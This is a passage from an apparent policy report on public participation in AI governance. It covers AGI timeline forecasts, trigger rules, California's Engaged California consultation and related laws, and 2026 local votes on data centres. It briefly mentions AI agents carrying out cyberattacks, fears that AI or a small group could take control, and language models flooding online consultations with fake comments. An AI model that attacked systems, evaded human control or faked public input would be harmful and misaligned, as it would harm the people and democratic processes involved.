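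The forecasts also change quickly. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters and found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the AI Futures Project expected general AI between 2029 and 2032 in February 2026, and nine months later it was writing about 2027. California's law on automated dismissals has the same nine-month gap between the governor's signature and its starting date. Bills tailored to the latest forecast would be out of date before they took effect.

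Using these forecasts to determine what the public may decide is also circular. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, but the public might choose such a slowdown, which would make their forecast wrong.

### Planning for the whole spread

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought, Ord argues that the evidence can't settle whether the short or the long forecasts are right. He thinks most people should stop trying to work out which are, and that a sensible forecast gives real weight to a wide range of years. His own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

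One reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly everyone whose forecast falls outside it is mistaken, including people who know things they don't. The other reason is that forecasters are much less certain than their headline dates suggest. When Ord wrote the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, with a 10% chance that it would come within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord took this to mean a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. The next term was the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would probably have planned for the wrong period. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved much earlier, so these figures are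 out of date, but a single year would still be a poor summary of it.

Ord warns against responding to the uncertainty by picking whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as usual just because it's also credible that it won't. Ord also warns against waiting until the experts agree. They probably won't agree until general AI is nearly here, and by then only crude, hurried responses will be possible.

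Ord recommends hedging against an early arrival of transformative AI, when society would be least prepared, without giving up on projects that take years. For example, writing a book, publishing it and getting people to read it takes about five years. Ord put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about one in five, so even if the book would be worthless after that arrival, it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

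The November forecasts make that discount much larger. If there is a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a five-year project that must finish before AI can do so keeps at most 35% to 65% of its value. The risk from 2028 to 2031 lowers that further. Ord's reasoning still holds with those numbers, but it would support fewer slow projects.

Mowshowitz forecasts a much earlier arrival but reaches a similar conclusion about planning. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Few single projects could avoid both faults. Ord's solution is for people to specialise, so that some prepare for an early arrival and others for a late one. For public participation, this might mean that one group runs a quick consultation on a bill already before a legislature while another spends years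 building up a union. Neither group would have to be right about the date, as long as not every group prepares for the same one.

### Which arguments need a date

The argument from present effects doesn't depend on when general AI arrives. An employee dismissed on a computer's recommendation has a grievance now, and a county deciding whether to rezone a field has to hold its hearing regardless of whether general AI is two years away or forty. Observer argues that even if all progress stopped, the AI already in use would take more than a decade to work its way through institutions and labour markets. That estimate is hard to verify, but the general point seems right, since employers are still reorganising around tools they have already bought.

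The principle that people should have a say in what affects their basic interests doesn't depend on when general AI arrives. Neither does the argument that ordinary people know things experts miss, although a payroll clerk can keep pointing out the software's mistakes only while still employed.

The legitimacy argument applies whenever general AI arrives. If a few companies have no right to remake society without permission, they have no right to do it in 2027 or in 2050. But Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide whether anyone should build general AI, and the public would have to decide before it is built, so the time available depends on when it could arrive.

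#### Urgency and lock-in

Other arguments depend on the date directly. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the foundations of modern AI, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari replied to a similar warning by saying that action "can't wait until 2027". If that is right, it's a strong reason to act quickly, but not obviously a reason to involve the public. A president who believed it could sign an emergency order without asking anyone. Anyone who argues for participation because time is short also has to claim that a decision made without the public would be worse, or that people wouldn't accept it for long.

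The usual reason for the hurry is lock-in, the point after which a choice is too difficult or expensive to reverse. Lock-in often has little to do with general AI. Once a company has built a data centre on farmland, the land is hard to return to farming, even if AI never improves again. A public stake in a company can also become unaffordable, because a government that pays the market price needs ten times as much money if the shares rise tenfold.

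A forecast of when general AI will arrive is therefore a poor guide to when most of these choices close. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes between the time until someone develops an AI system, until it affects the physical world, and until a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can't in practice change the outcome. These three points could be years apart or nearly simultaneous. The date that matters to a county board is when construction starts, but the forecast matters a great deal to someone worried about losing control of AI altogether.

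#### Leverage while employers need workers

Carvalho argues that ordinary people have the leverage to win concessions while the rich need their labour, and may lose it afterwards. The argument mainly requires that people secure lasting protections before employers can do without their labour. Someone could accept it without any idea whether that will happen in 2028 or 2060, but they would need a date to decide whether to drop everything else and organise now.

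The loss of leverage may also be less gradual than it sounds. Suppose a week-long strike stops $10 million of production, and then AI learns to do 70% of the work. If the tasks are separate, the strike now stops only $3 million, and the workers have lost most of their bargaining power. But if every product needs the other 30% of the tasks, the strike still stops the whole $10 million. The workers then keep all their leverage until AI can do the last essential task, and their union might feel as strong as ever until shortly before they lose it.

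The date also varies by job. Ord suggests that even an extraordinarily intelligent AI might start out like a brilliant graduate, ready for an entry-level post but without the experience and relationships that senior jobs require. Acquiring those could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. On that view, junior staff would lose their leverage long before senior staff did, which would put them at a disadvantage unless the two groups bargained together. People would also keep their votes, which don't depend on anyone needing their labour, but Carvalho worries that votes count for less when voters have no other power.

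### When the forecast changes the choice

A simple calculation helps to show when someone deciding whether to run a participatory process needs to know the date. Let *P* be the chance that the process finishes before general AI arrives, *B* its value if it does, *A* its value if it finishes afterwards, and *C* its cost. Then

net value = *P* × *B* + (1 − *P*) × *A* − *C*.

The illustrative numbers below compare a cheap process that keeps some of its value if it finishes late with an expensive one that is worthless if late. Someone who expects general AI very soon might use a *P* of 0.4, and someone who thinks it is decades away might use 0.97. A *P* of 0.8 corresponds to Ord's view of a five-year project.

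| Chance of finishing in time (*P*) | Useful even if late (*B* = 10, *A* = 4, *C* = 2) | Worthless if late (*B* = 10, *A* = 0, *C* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 3 |
| 0.97 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

If *A* = 4 and *C* = 2, the process is worth running whatever the forecast. Even if it were certain to finish late, its net value would be 4 − 2 = 2. If *A* = 0 and *C* = 5, it is worth running only if *P* is above 0.5, so people whose forecasts put *P* on opposite sides of 0.5 should make different choices.

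The formula can also be written as (*A* − *C*) + *P* × (*B* − *A*). If finishing early is at least as good as finishing late, the result can't be negative when *A* is at least *C*. So the case for a process is independent of the forecast only if the process is worth its cost even when it finishes late. It isn't enough for its organisers to say they would have wanted it anyway.

Whether a process meets that condition depends on what it produces. A union contract that requires an employer to retrain people before replacing them could still be useful after general AI arrives, if there are still jobs to retrain for. A payment to citizens that grows with AI companies' profits might be worth more then. A panel's advice on whether to let a company train a particular model would be worth almost nothing once the company had trained it. *A* could be negative if a late process makes it look as though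 the public consented to a decision officials had already made, which is the kind of empty ritual Arnstein criticized.

A process with a positive result may still not be the best one available. A quicker alternative might, for example, have *B* = 7, *A* = 3 and *C* = 1. On a short forecast, it might have a 0.9 chance of finishing in time, which would make it worth 5.6, compared with 4.4 for the slower process. On a long forecast, it would almost certainly finish in time and be worth 6, compared with 7.8 for the slower process. Both are worth doing on either forecast, but anyone who can run only one still has to consider when general AI is likely to arrive.

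The costs should also include what else the organisers could have done with their time. A union with three negotiators can't send all three to both a contract negotiation and a state hearing on the same day. This cost is easy to leave out of *C*, which makes participation look less dependent on the forecast than it is.

### Too slow, or too early

People who expect general AI soon will most naturally object that participation takes too long. If Hinton is right about Congress, then by the time a panel had spent a year recruiting its members and reporting, Congress could no longer do much. This objection is hard to answer for decisions about how fast companies develop general AI, because *A* is close to zero there and the case depends almost entirely on *P*.

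The objection is much weaker for other decisions. A public process about layoffs or the site of a data centre has to finish before the employer or the county acts, not before general AI arrives. Legislatures are slow too, though people who raise the objection tend to compare participation with a government that acts immediately. A law that people don't accept may also not survive the next election. Some of the delay is avoidable. Organisers could recruit a panel and agree on its powers before anyone knows exactly what it will discuss, much as courts keep lists of potential jurors, but only if somebody pays for this in advance.

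People with long forecasts have the opposite complaint, that if the chance of general AI by 2039 is only about 20%, a panel that meets in 2027 to decide how to share its benefits may be wasting everyone's time. The panel would be discussing companies that might not exist when general AI arrives and technology that nobody has invented yet. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that the leading companies and the core technology could be different again nine years from now. A tax on tokens, for instance, would make little sense if providers stopped measuring usage in tokens.

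In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why waiting doesn't solve this. Early in a technology's life, people could change it fairly cheaply, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, businesses and households have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

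The dilemma applies to experts and officials as much as to the public, since it was a royal commission that worried about dust. It therefore doesn't justify leaving AI to experts. It might justify leaving AI alone, but then the companies' choices would become entrenched, and Collingridge didn't recommend that. He preferred decisions that people can monitor and easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. For a public panel in 2027, that would mean choosing a temporary rule with a review date over a permanent one, and writing it in terms of things that are likely to last, such as income and profits, rather than current products.

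Some early decisions can't be made reversible, though. A country can't build general AI for a trial period and be confident of getting rid of it afterwards. Lazar and Pascal would presumably take that as a reason to ask permission first, and Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions seems to support the same conclusion.

People who campaign for participation also take a risk if they rely on a forecast that general AI will arrive soon. Ord expects that when a named year passes without incident, many people will dismiss whoever mentioned it. If a campaign persuades a legislature to hold public hearings by saying that general AI will arrive in 2027, and it doesn't, the hearings could lose support even though the layoffs and data centres under discussion are real. A campaign that starts from those present effects avoids this risk.

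### What if the change is sudden?

A sceptic might suspect that calling participation "independent of timelines" tacitly assumes a gradual transition. On this view, the result in the favourable example depends entirely on the large value of *A*, which requires that after general AI arrives, employers still bargain, officials still obey the law, and voters can still replace those officials. If general AI led within months to a small group, or the AI itself, taking control, a late process would have no value, however sensible its recommendations.

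The case for public participation depends partly on when general AI arrives, because most of the proposals assume that institutions will survive long enough to carry them out. Some people think they may not. Mowshowitz reports that Eli Lifland, who led the writing of the AI Futures Project's update, worries that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. But according to Mother Jones, even most people in the AI safety community think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

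A sudden advance in the technology also need not change the economy suddenly. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes evidence from METR that language models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding in a few years. That would be very fast for someone halfway through training for a job that depends on the task, but it is long enough to negotiate a contract or hold a referendum. The lag Ord describes between intelligence and experience would spread the change over a longer period.

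For questions about jobs and income, a fairly gradual transition seems a reasonable assumption, although anyone who makes it should state it openly. The assumption is much less safe for questions about who controls the most powerful systems, because an AI doesn't need a chief executive's 20 years of experience to help somebody break into computer networks. The part of the case that concerns political power therefore depends on both when general AI arrives and how quickly its effects follow.

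### Rules that take effect when something happens

A legislature or the public can avoid arguing about dates by agreeing now on a trigger rule, a policy that takes effect when a measured condition is met, such as a sharp rise in unemployment. People who expect mass unemployment in 2028 and people who don't expect it at all can vote for the same rule, because the sceptics think it will never take effect. The rising rate in Casar's tax bill is a partial example.

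In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a well-known rule of this kind for recessions in general. The government would automatically send payments to households once the three-month average of the unemployment rate had risen at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. Congress wouldn't first have to agree that a recession had begun and pass a bill.

Any such rule depends on choosing the right measure. A rule tied to the unemployment rate would have registered an improvement in November 2026 even though US employers cut jobs, because the rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. The labour share is no better on its own, since it was falling long before language models existed. An alternative is to measure the technology directly. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested helping to pace development by tracking its models'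 perplexity, which is roughly how badly they predict the next piece of text. Perplexity could give an earlier warning than employment figures, but it would be hard to explain at a public meeting why a small fall in it should raise taxes.

People can also manipulate the measure once money depends on it. If California taxed employers who name automation as the cause in its new layoff notices, those employers would have a reason to blame weak demand instead. Manipulation is even easier when a company controls the data. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company may already have crossed it. But the phrase is open to interpretation, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that outsiders would need to settle the question.

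Data also arrive late. Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4% and then rises by 0.3 points a month from January. The three-month average is 4.1% in January, 4.3% in February and 4.6% in March, so Sahm's condition is first met in March. By then the monthly rate is 4.9%, and about 1.5 million more people in the US are out of work than in December. The government would normally publish the March figure in April. A response in April would still be much faster than Congress usually manages, and may be fast enough for a recession.

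A rule that waits for unemployment to rise might not be good enough for AI, because it assumes that the government will still be able to collect the tax or enforce the law by then. The rule would take effect too late if workers lost their leverage before the unemployment figures showed it, or if AI companies had become powerful enough to get it repealed. Rules based on what AI can do would respond earlier, but they rely on tests that the companies understand better than anyone else. A legislature could use both, with a capability threshold that starts an inspection and an unemployment threshold that starts payments. It would still have to decide who may see the companies' data, and it would be wise to do so while the companies still need its permission for some of what they do.

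## California's public deliberation on AI and work

In 2026 California asked its residents what the government should do about AI and jobs, without requiring anyone to agree first on when general AI would arrive. The state used Engaged California, an online programme in which residents answer questions, some discuss the answers in small groups, and officials turn the results into recommendations. Officials kept every decision, so the programme counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, although it included some deliberation and Governor Gavin Newsom's office calls it deliberative democracy.

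### The pilots

Newsom announced the programme in February 2025. Its first pilot asked survivors of that winter's Los Angeles wildfires what they needed to recover. The state invited more than 3,000 residents, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*, and over 900 took part, according to a Senate analysis in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), though the governor's office later wrote of "thousands of local voices". Participants weighed 19 policy options and chose five top needs. The Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), an op-ed by someone involved in the pilot, credits their plan with shaping decisions on burying utility lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. Officials would probably have considered all three after a fire anyway, so it is hard to know how much difference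 the pilot made.

In July 2025 the state invited its roughly 247,000 employees to suggest ways of making government more efficient. Over 1,450, about 0.6%, took part, and the office sorted their roughly 2,500 ideas into 10 themes and 65 subthemes.

The fire pilot cost about $1 million, or roughly $1,100 per participant, including some of the cost of developing the programme. The employee pilot cost about $100,000, or $70 per participant. Now that the platform exists, another consultation may be fairly cheap, which would make it easier to justify even though its results might come late.

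### The questionnaire and the discussions

Governor Newsom opened Engaged California to all Californians on 7 May 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) announced an open questionnaire, followed by live discussions among a smaller group and then a report. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* lists the three questions, which asked how AI had affected people's jobs and workplaces, how they expected it to affect the economy, and what the government should do about these effects. The governor's administration had chosen the topic. None of the questions depended on a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, although the second asked people for their own predictions.

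The questionnaire closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), and small-group discussions followed. The office had planned to hold them online, guided by trained facilitators or staff, and to pick participants by lottery from interested questionnaire respondents. It also planned to take the topics from the questionnaire answers, which would have given the public some influence over the agenda.

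The office's analysts used a language model to help them read the comments, asking it in plain language what themes were emerging and using it to help sort the comments into categories for the report. Officials said this helped them find policy ideas that people hadn't framed as proposals. For example, a payroll clerk might complain that new software keeps underpaying the night shift, and the model might file this under "audits of workplace software". That could be useful, but it adds a proposal the clerk didn't make.

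The choice of categories can also change which concern ranks first. Suppose that out of 100 people, 25 want AI companies to pay for the harm they cause and 60 want help for workers, split evenly among retraining, income support, limits on layoffs and a tax on AI. If analysts count each remedy separately, company liability ranks first with 25 people, against 15 for each kind of help. If they group the four remedies, help for workers ranks first, by 60 to 25.

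Outsiders can check for this if they have the comments. Jarrett Krumrei, the office's lead product manager, called open-sourcing the project's data, code and methodology a "key principle", and Government Technology reported that the raw data were available for independent analysis. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose California office helped develop the programme, analysts in the Los Angeles pilot had also linked their recommendations to what participants wrote. Readers can use those links to check whether a recommendation follows from the comments.

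### Who took part

Over 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's results page. That is about one in every 14,000 of the state's 39 million residents.

The 2,700 participants chose to take part, so they may not be representative of Californians, though a random sample of that size would be accurate enough even in a state this large. DHM Research's *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff* found in April 2026 that 54% of employed Californians used AI tools at work at least sometimes. If these workers were twice as likely as others to fill in the questionnaire, they would make up about 70% of the workers who answered.

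A skew like that could easily change the results, because Californians' experiences of AI differ a lot. According to the Los Angeles Times op-ed, half of Bay Area residents think AI has already changed their career paths, while majorities elsewhere in the state say it hasn't affected their jobs. Women are also considerably more likely than men to fear that AI will harm them economically.

#### Were the discussion groups balanced?

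The governor's office promised that the discussion groups would reflect the California workforce, and the op-ed promised a "random and representative" set of people. A simple lottery among volunteers could not ensure that. If 70% of the volunteers used AI at work, then on average 70% of the people drawn would too, whatever the share in the workforce. The organisers could have corrected this by holding separate lotteries for people who used AI and people who didn't, and for different regions and occupations. They had asked participants for information about themselves, so they could have done some of this.

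It is unclear whether they did. The results page gives a single total for the questionnaire and the discussions, and describes the effort only as working "to get answers from diverse groups all over the state", which is less ambitious than the plan.

Even perfectly balanced groups would have missed people with no interest in AI, because everyone in them had already volunteered once. A group that reflects the workforce also leaves out most retired people and many students, although students have a large stake in whether entry-level jobs survive.

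### A consultation about work that wasn't mostly about work

Newsom announced the report on 13 October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes drew the strongest support:

1. holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause
2. protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
3. setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely

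The announcement gives no percentages for any of them, but it quotes individual suggestions, including more transparency about data centres, tests for bias before companies release a model, and making companies "open up their black box".

None of the three themes is specifically about jobs, which is odd for a consultation on AI and work. Californians do worry about jobs, and in the DHM poll, 55% thought the AI industry was reducing the availability of good-paying ones.

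The invitation was probably part of the reason. An early version of the questionnaire page from Engaged California (2026) listed five concerns as prompts. Three were about displaced workers, entry-level jobs and the wage gap, and the other two were about whether people could trust AI's work and "ethics and privacy". The last of the three questions asked what the government should do, and someone who had just read about ethics and privacy might well propose a safety rule. The prompts explain the third theme better than the second, because none of them mentioned water, electricity or data centres. Participants seem to have brought those up themselves, as the residents in Denver did with shop credit.

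Jobs may also have ranked lower because the state was looking for actions that many participants supported. Most people can agree that a company should answer for harm it causes, but they may disagree about whether to protect existing jobs or retrain people for new ones, or whether a tax on AI would make California lose its lead. A concern that nearly everyone shares can therefore be missing from the results if people want different remedies.

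Some of the difference may be only in the labels, since "Where and how AI can be used" could include limits on using it to dismiss people. Route Fifty's *California's 'digital democracy' initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026) describes a survey of 1,588 people in which 92% supported transparency and accountability requirements for employers who use AI. People may therefore think of accountability as a way to protect workers.

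The governor's office may also have chosen which results to emphasise. Its announcement then lists laws Newsom had already signed, several of which fit the three themes well. The percentages and the comments under each theme would help show whether the announcement reflects what participants cared about most.

### What the state did with the findings

On 21 May, two weeks after the questionnaire opened, Newsom signed an executive order on workers whom AI might displace. The Miami Herald's *Gavin Newsom orders California to plan for aid to workers* (2026) describes the order's main instructions. The state's labour agency must identify programmes that could retrain workers, and work with unions on how collective bargaining could deal with AI. Another department must build a dashboard that tracks AI-related layoffs. The dashboard could one day supply the data for a trigger rule.

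The order also directs agencies to incorporate the findings from Engaged California "to the extent practicable". This is a stronger commitment than most consultations get, because officials made it before they knew what people would say. But the clause sets no deadline and doesn't specify who judges what is practicable. The commitment is weaker still because some of the themes fall outside an agency's powers. A labour agency can use advice on retraining, but it can't make AI companies liable for harm or limit how much water a data centre uses.

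The dates also limit what the report could have influenced.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The questionnaire opens |
| 21 May | Newsom signs the order on displaced workers |
| 2 July | The questionnaire closes |
| 31 August | The legislature passes its last bills of the session |
| 30 September | Newsom's deadline for signing or vetoing those bills |
| 13 October | Newsom announces the report |
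| November | A panel of experts makes recommendations on AI risks |
| 7 December | Legislators return and can propose new bills |

Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. One was SB 947, which limits automated dismissals. Newsom signed it and other worker protections on 30 September, as the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced that day. The report was not yet public, so none of these laws can be credited to it. Officials may have read the comments earlier, but there is no sign that the comments changed a bill.

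Even if the report had been on time, it would have come too late for the legislature, because the office planned to publish it in September, after the final votes. The whole process took just over five months, so if the state had opened the questionnaire in January, it could have had a report by mid-June, with more than two months of the session left. The organisers could have planned this from the legislative calendar without a forecast of general AI.

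In the autumn, after AI agents carried out high-profile cyberattacks, Newsom turned to a panel of four experts for proposals on dangerous AI systems. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel recommended independent audits, state safety standards and a power to shut down dangerous systems. In the same week, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents. The recommendations and the lawsuit both fit what participants in Engaged California had asked for, but the cyberattacks are enough to explain them.

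By early December, almost seven months after the questionnaire opened, no law or agency decision seems to have resulted from the findings, so the lead time from public input to policy is at least that long. The legislative session now beginning is the first real opportunity to act on the findings, but Newsom will soon leave office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to keep the order and, if so, how seriously agencies take it.

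### What AB 2103 makes permanent

A change of governor could also have ended Engaged California, since Newsom's administration had created it without a law. Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin wrote AB 2103 to prevent that. Newsom signed the bill on 19 September (Chapter 332, Statutes of 2026), and it establishes the programme in law from 1 January 2027.

The "permanent" programme does not guarantee that any deliberation will take place. The Office of Data and Innovation must maintain the platform, but it has to run a deliberation only when an authorised person has selected a topic and one of three further conditions holds: the legislature has provided money specifically for the programme, another state body is willing to pay, or the governor has proclaimed a state of emergency. The emergency condition works rather like a trigger rule, since a crisis could start a public deliberation without a new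 budget vote.

#### Who picks the topics

Three officials can select a topic: the leaders of the two houses of the legislature, and the Secretary of Government Operations, who belongs to the governor's administration. It must be a topic the state could reasonably act on. The public has no formal way to propose one.

In the original bill, the office would have chosen topics after consulting "stakeholders", who might have included the public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2103* (2026) objected that this left the decision to the office's director alone, and proposed giving legislative leaders a role. The amendments made the choice of topics more accountable to elected officials but removed the only mention of consulting the public about it.

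The committee also weakened the rule on participants. The original bill required the office to "ensure" a diverse group that reflected California's population, whereas the final law requires it to "solicit participation from a diverse group". The office could probably comply by inviting everyone, even if most of those who took part were software engineers in San Francisco.

Outside organisations may help fund the programme, but funders may not select topics or take part in the deliberation. It is less clear whether they could advise on the briefing materials, which can influence a discussion just as much.

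#### What the office must report

The strongest part of the law is an annual report to the legislature's budget committee, due by 1 February. The full text in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026) requires the office to give:

- the topic, who requested it and the problem it was meant to solve
- the data used in the deliberation
- the number of participants, and how the office found and contacted them
- every recommendation, and whether it needs a new law or more money
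- for earlier deliberations, whether the state carried out the recommendations and whether they helped

The last item would make it much harder for officials to forget a consultation they had announced. The report due in February 2027 will presumably be the first under these rules, and it should show whether the AI consultation counts as a deliberation that the office has to follow up.

The law also requires the office to report whether participants met certain criteria. For those criteria, it mistakenly cites the duty to keep the platform up to date instead of the rule about diverse participants. Officials can guess what legislators meant, but the mistake gives them an excuse to report less than they should about who took part.

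Under AB 2103, no agency has to carry out a recommendation or even reply to one. That may help explain why the bill was uncontroversial, since technology companies would probably have fought a bill that made the public's conclusions about AI binding. The Assembly approved the final version by 79 votes to none, and the legislature's analyses list no opponents. Its supporters included two technology trade associations, TechNet and TechCA, and Project Liberty, which builds online tools for public deliberation and whose institute advises the programme.

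### Can an AI system take part?

Anyone running a consultation that accepts answers online has to worry about who, or what, is sending them. This wasn't a serious problem in the Los Angeles pilot, where moderators had to deal with fewer than 5% of posts, and most of those were spam. But language models can now produce hundreds of plausible and distinct comments at almost no cost. If 540 of 2,700 participants (20%) supported a proposal, someone could raise its apparent support to 28% by adding 300 automated comments in favour.

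Another California law, SB 1159, addresses part of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026), AI systems, robots and autonomous agents will have no right of their own to request public records. People may still use AI to make requests, but not in greater numbers or more often than a person ordinarily would. Agencies may use certain tools to check whether a submission came from AI. The law also prohibits using AI in place of a real person at a public meeting, which conflicts with proposals for AI delegates that would speak on people's behalf.

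The distinction between helping a person and replacing one seems sensible, since it lets someone who speaks little English have a model draft a records request but not send a thousand agents to file requests all day. Deciding what counts as ordinary will be harder, because an investigative reporter may file more requests in a week than most people do in their lives. SB 1159 may not protect Engaged California from automated answers, because an online questionnaire is neither a records request nor, in the usual sense, a meeting. The office may have to set a rule on such answers itself, using its power under AB 2103 to write standards for the platform.

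## Local votes on data centres and the 2026 US elections

Some participants in Engaged California wrote about data centres even though the questionnaire was about work, and officials were free to ignore their comments. Voters in dozens of American towns had much more power in 2026. They could write limits on data centres into local law, overturn a council's decision or remove the officials who had made it.

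### How a measure gets onto the ballot

Residents can often put a local measure on the ballot by collecting signatures, or a council can refer one to them. Residents started more than half of the data-centre measures in the November 2026 elections, according to the news site Capital B. The number of signatures they needed varied widely. Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, required 40. Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval for* (2026) reports that petitioners there needed 3,915 and the clerk certified 3,927.

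A petition can propose a new rule (an initiative) or ask voters to overturn something the council has just approved (a referendum). Councils sometimes refer decisions to voters themselves. In Monterey Park, California, the council paused new data centre proposals and referred a permanent ban to voters, who approved it in June by 10,321 votes to 1,362. The company behind the proposed data centre had already withdrawn its application, according to CBS News' *Monterey Park's data center ban receives overwhelming support in special election*.

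Collecting enough signatures doesn't guarantee a vote, because courts generally allow voters to make laws but not to take administrative decisions, such as whether one company gets a permit. KSHB's *Edgerton, Kansas voters to decide on 10-year data center ban in spring* reports that a judge ruled the Edgerton petition legislative, so the city had to adopt it or hold a vote. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court kept stricter rules proposed by petitioners in Wilmington off the ballot. The court said the city had no authority to enforce a clause that would have let residents sue over zoning violations.

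Courts may invalidate a measure even after voters pass it. When business groups sued Port Washington, Wisconsin, over a referendum, a judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result could be invalid, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

Many of the Ohio measures amended a city charter, which works like a local constitution, so a council can't undo them with an ordinary vote. In Monterey Park, only another public vote can lift the ban. Some measures are only advisory. In Monroeville, Ohio, 87% voted against allowing data centres, but the village could still allow them, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

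### Forty out of forty-one

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review (2026). Other trackers counted between 45 and 50 measures. Ballotpedia's total of at least 50 covers all of 2026 (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026), so it includes earlier votes such as Monterey Park's.

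The Ohio totals also depend on what is counted. Voters in 18 communities favoured limits, as WOWO, an Indiana radio station, reported. Wilmington held four referendums on separate pieces of land, and counting each one brings the total to 21, the figure in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Adding the recalls of four officials makes 25.

The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is misleading because most of the measures were milder than a ban. The article itself reports that at least six places voted for an outright ban. Ohio's 18 communities divide as follows.

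| Type of measure | Communities | Details | Share favouring limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 3 | Hubbard, Granville, Upper Sandusky | 76–82% |
| Cap on size | 8 | 25 megawatts in seven places, 7.5 in Urbana | 61–80% |
| Review, public vote or financial guarantee | 4 | Grove City, Perry, Monroe, Sprigg | 53–87% |
| Reversal of a particular decision | 2 | Wilmington, Ashville | 79% or more |
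| Advisory question | 1 | Monroeville | 87% |

Other places adopted moratoriums, which pause new projects while officials write rules. Some last only 180 days. One in Kansas lasts ten years and applies to data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only voters can end it early.

The caps are popular because 25 megawatts roughly separates an ordinary data centre from the much larger campuses that companies build for AI. National Law Review cites critics who say the figure has no clear technical basis and relies on outdated data about typical facility size. The caps may also change what companies build. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the cap.

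Three of the review measures applied to large developments in general, and they had the three lowest shares of the vote in Ohio: 53% in Sprigg, 54.6% in Grove City and 60% in Monroe. Perry's measure was specifically about data centres. It requires companies that want tax incentives to post a bond backing their promises on jobs and revenue, and it won 87%. These are different towns, so the comparison is rough, but voters may have worried that a general rule would hinder businesses they wanted.

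### Piqua removes its commissioners

In November 2025 the commissioners of Piqua, Ohio, approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta on 600 acres of city-owned land. They used an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. Marty Pollock, a voter, said in WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026) that it felt as if officials had done it "sneakily". Commissioner Paul Simmons, who had voted against the project, said people who spoke at city meetings had faced indifference and ridicule.

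Residents responded with a charter amendment and a recall. The amendment won 67% of the vote. It applies only to data centres larger than 25 megawatts, though several news reports called it a ban on data centres. In a special election on the same day, more than 70% voted to remove Mayor James Vetter, Vice Mayor Frank DeBrosse and Commissioner William Walker. Turnout was 35.88%, according to WHIO-TV's *ELECTION 2026* (2026), so about a quarter of eligible voters removed them.

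The commissioners had defended the project to the end. Vetter called it "the best economic development Piqua has seen in 40 years", and Walker told WHIO-TV that it would bring jobs and tax revenue for schools. Residents talked about electricity bills and the water supply.

For two weeks after the recall, the city had too few commissioners to hold meetings. The recall's effect on the data centre is much less certain. The city told WHIO-TV it was unclear whether the amendment applied to Meta's project, which was already under way. Piqua votes on another amendment to the same part of the charter on 2 February 2027, this one about public health and general welfare.

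### Harwood votes the other way

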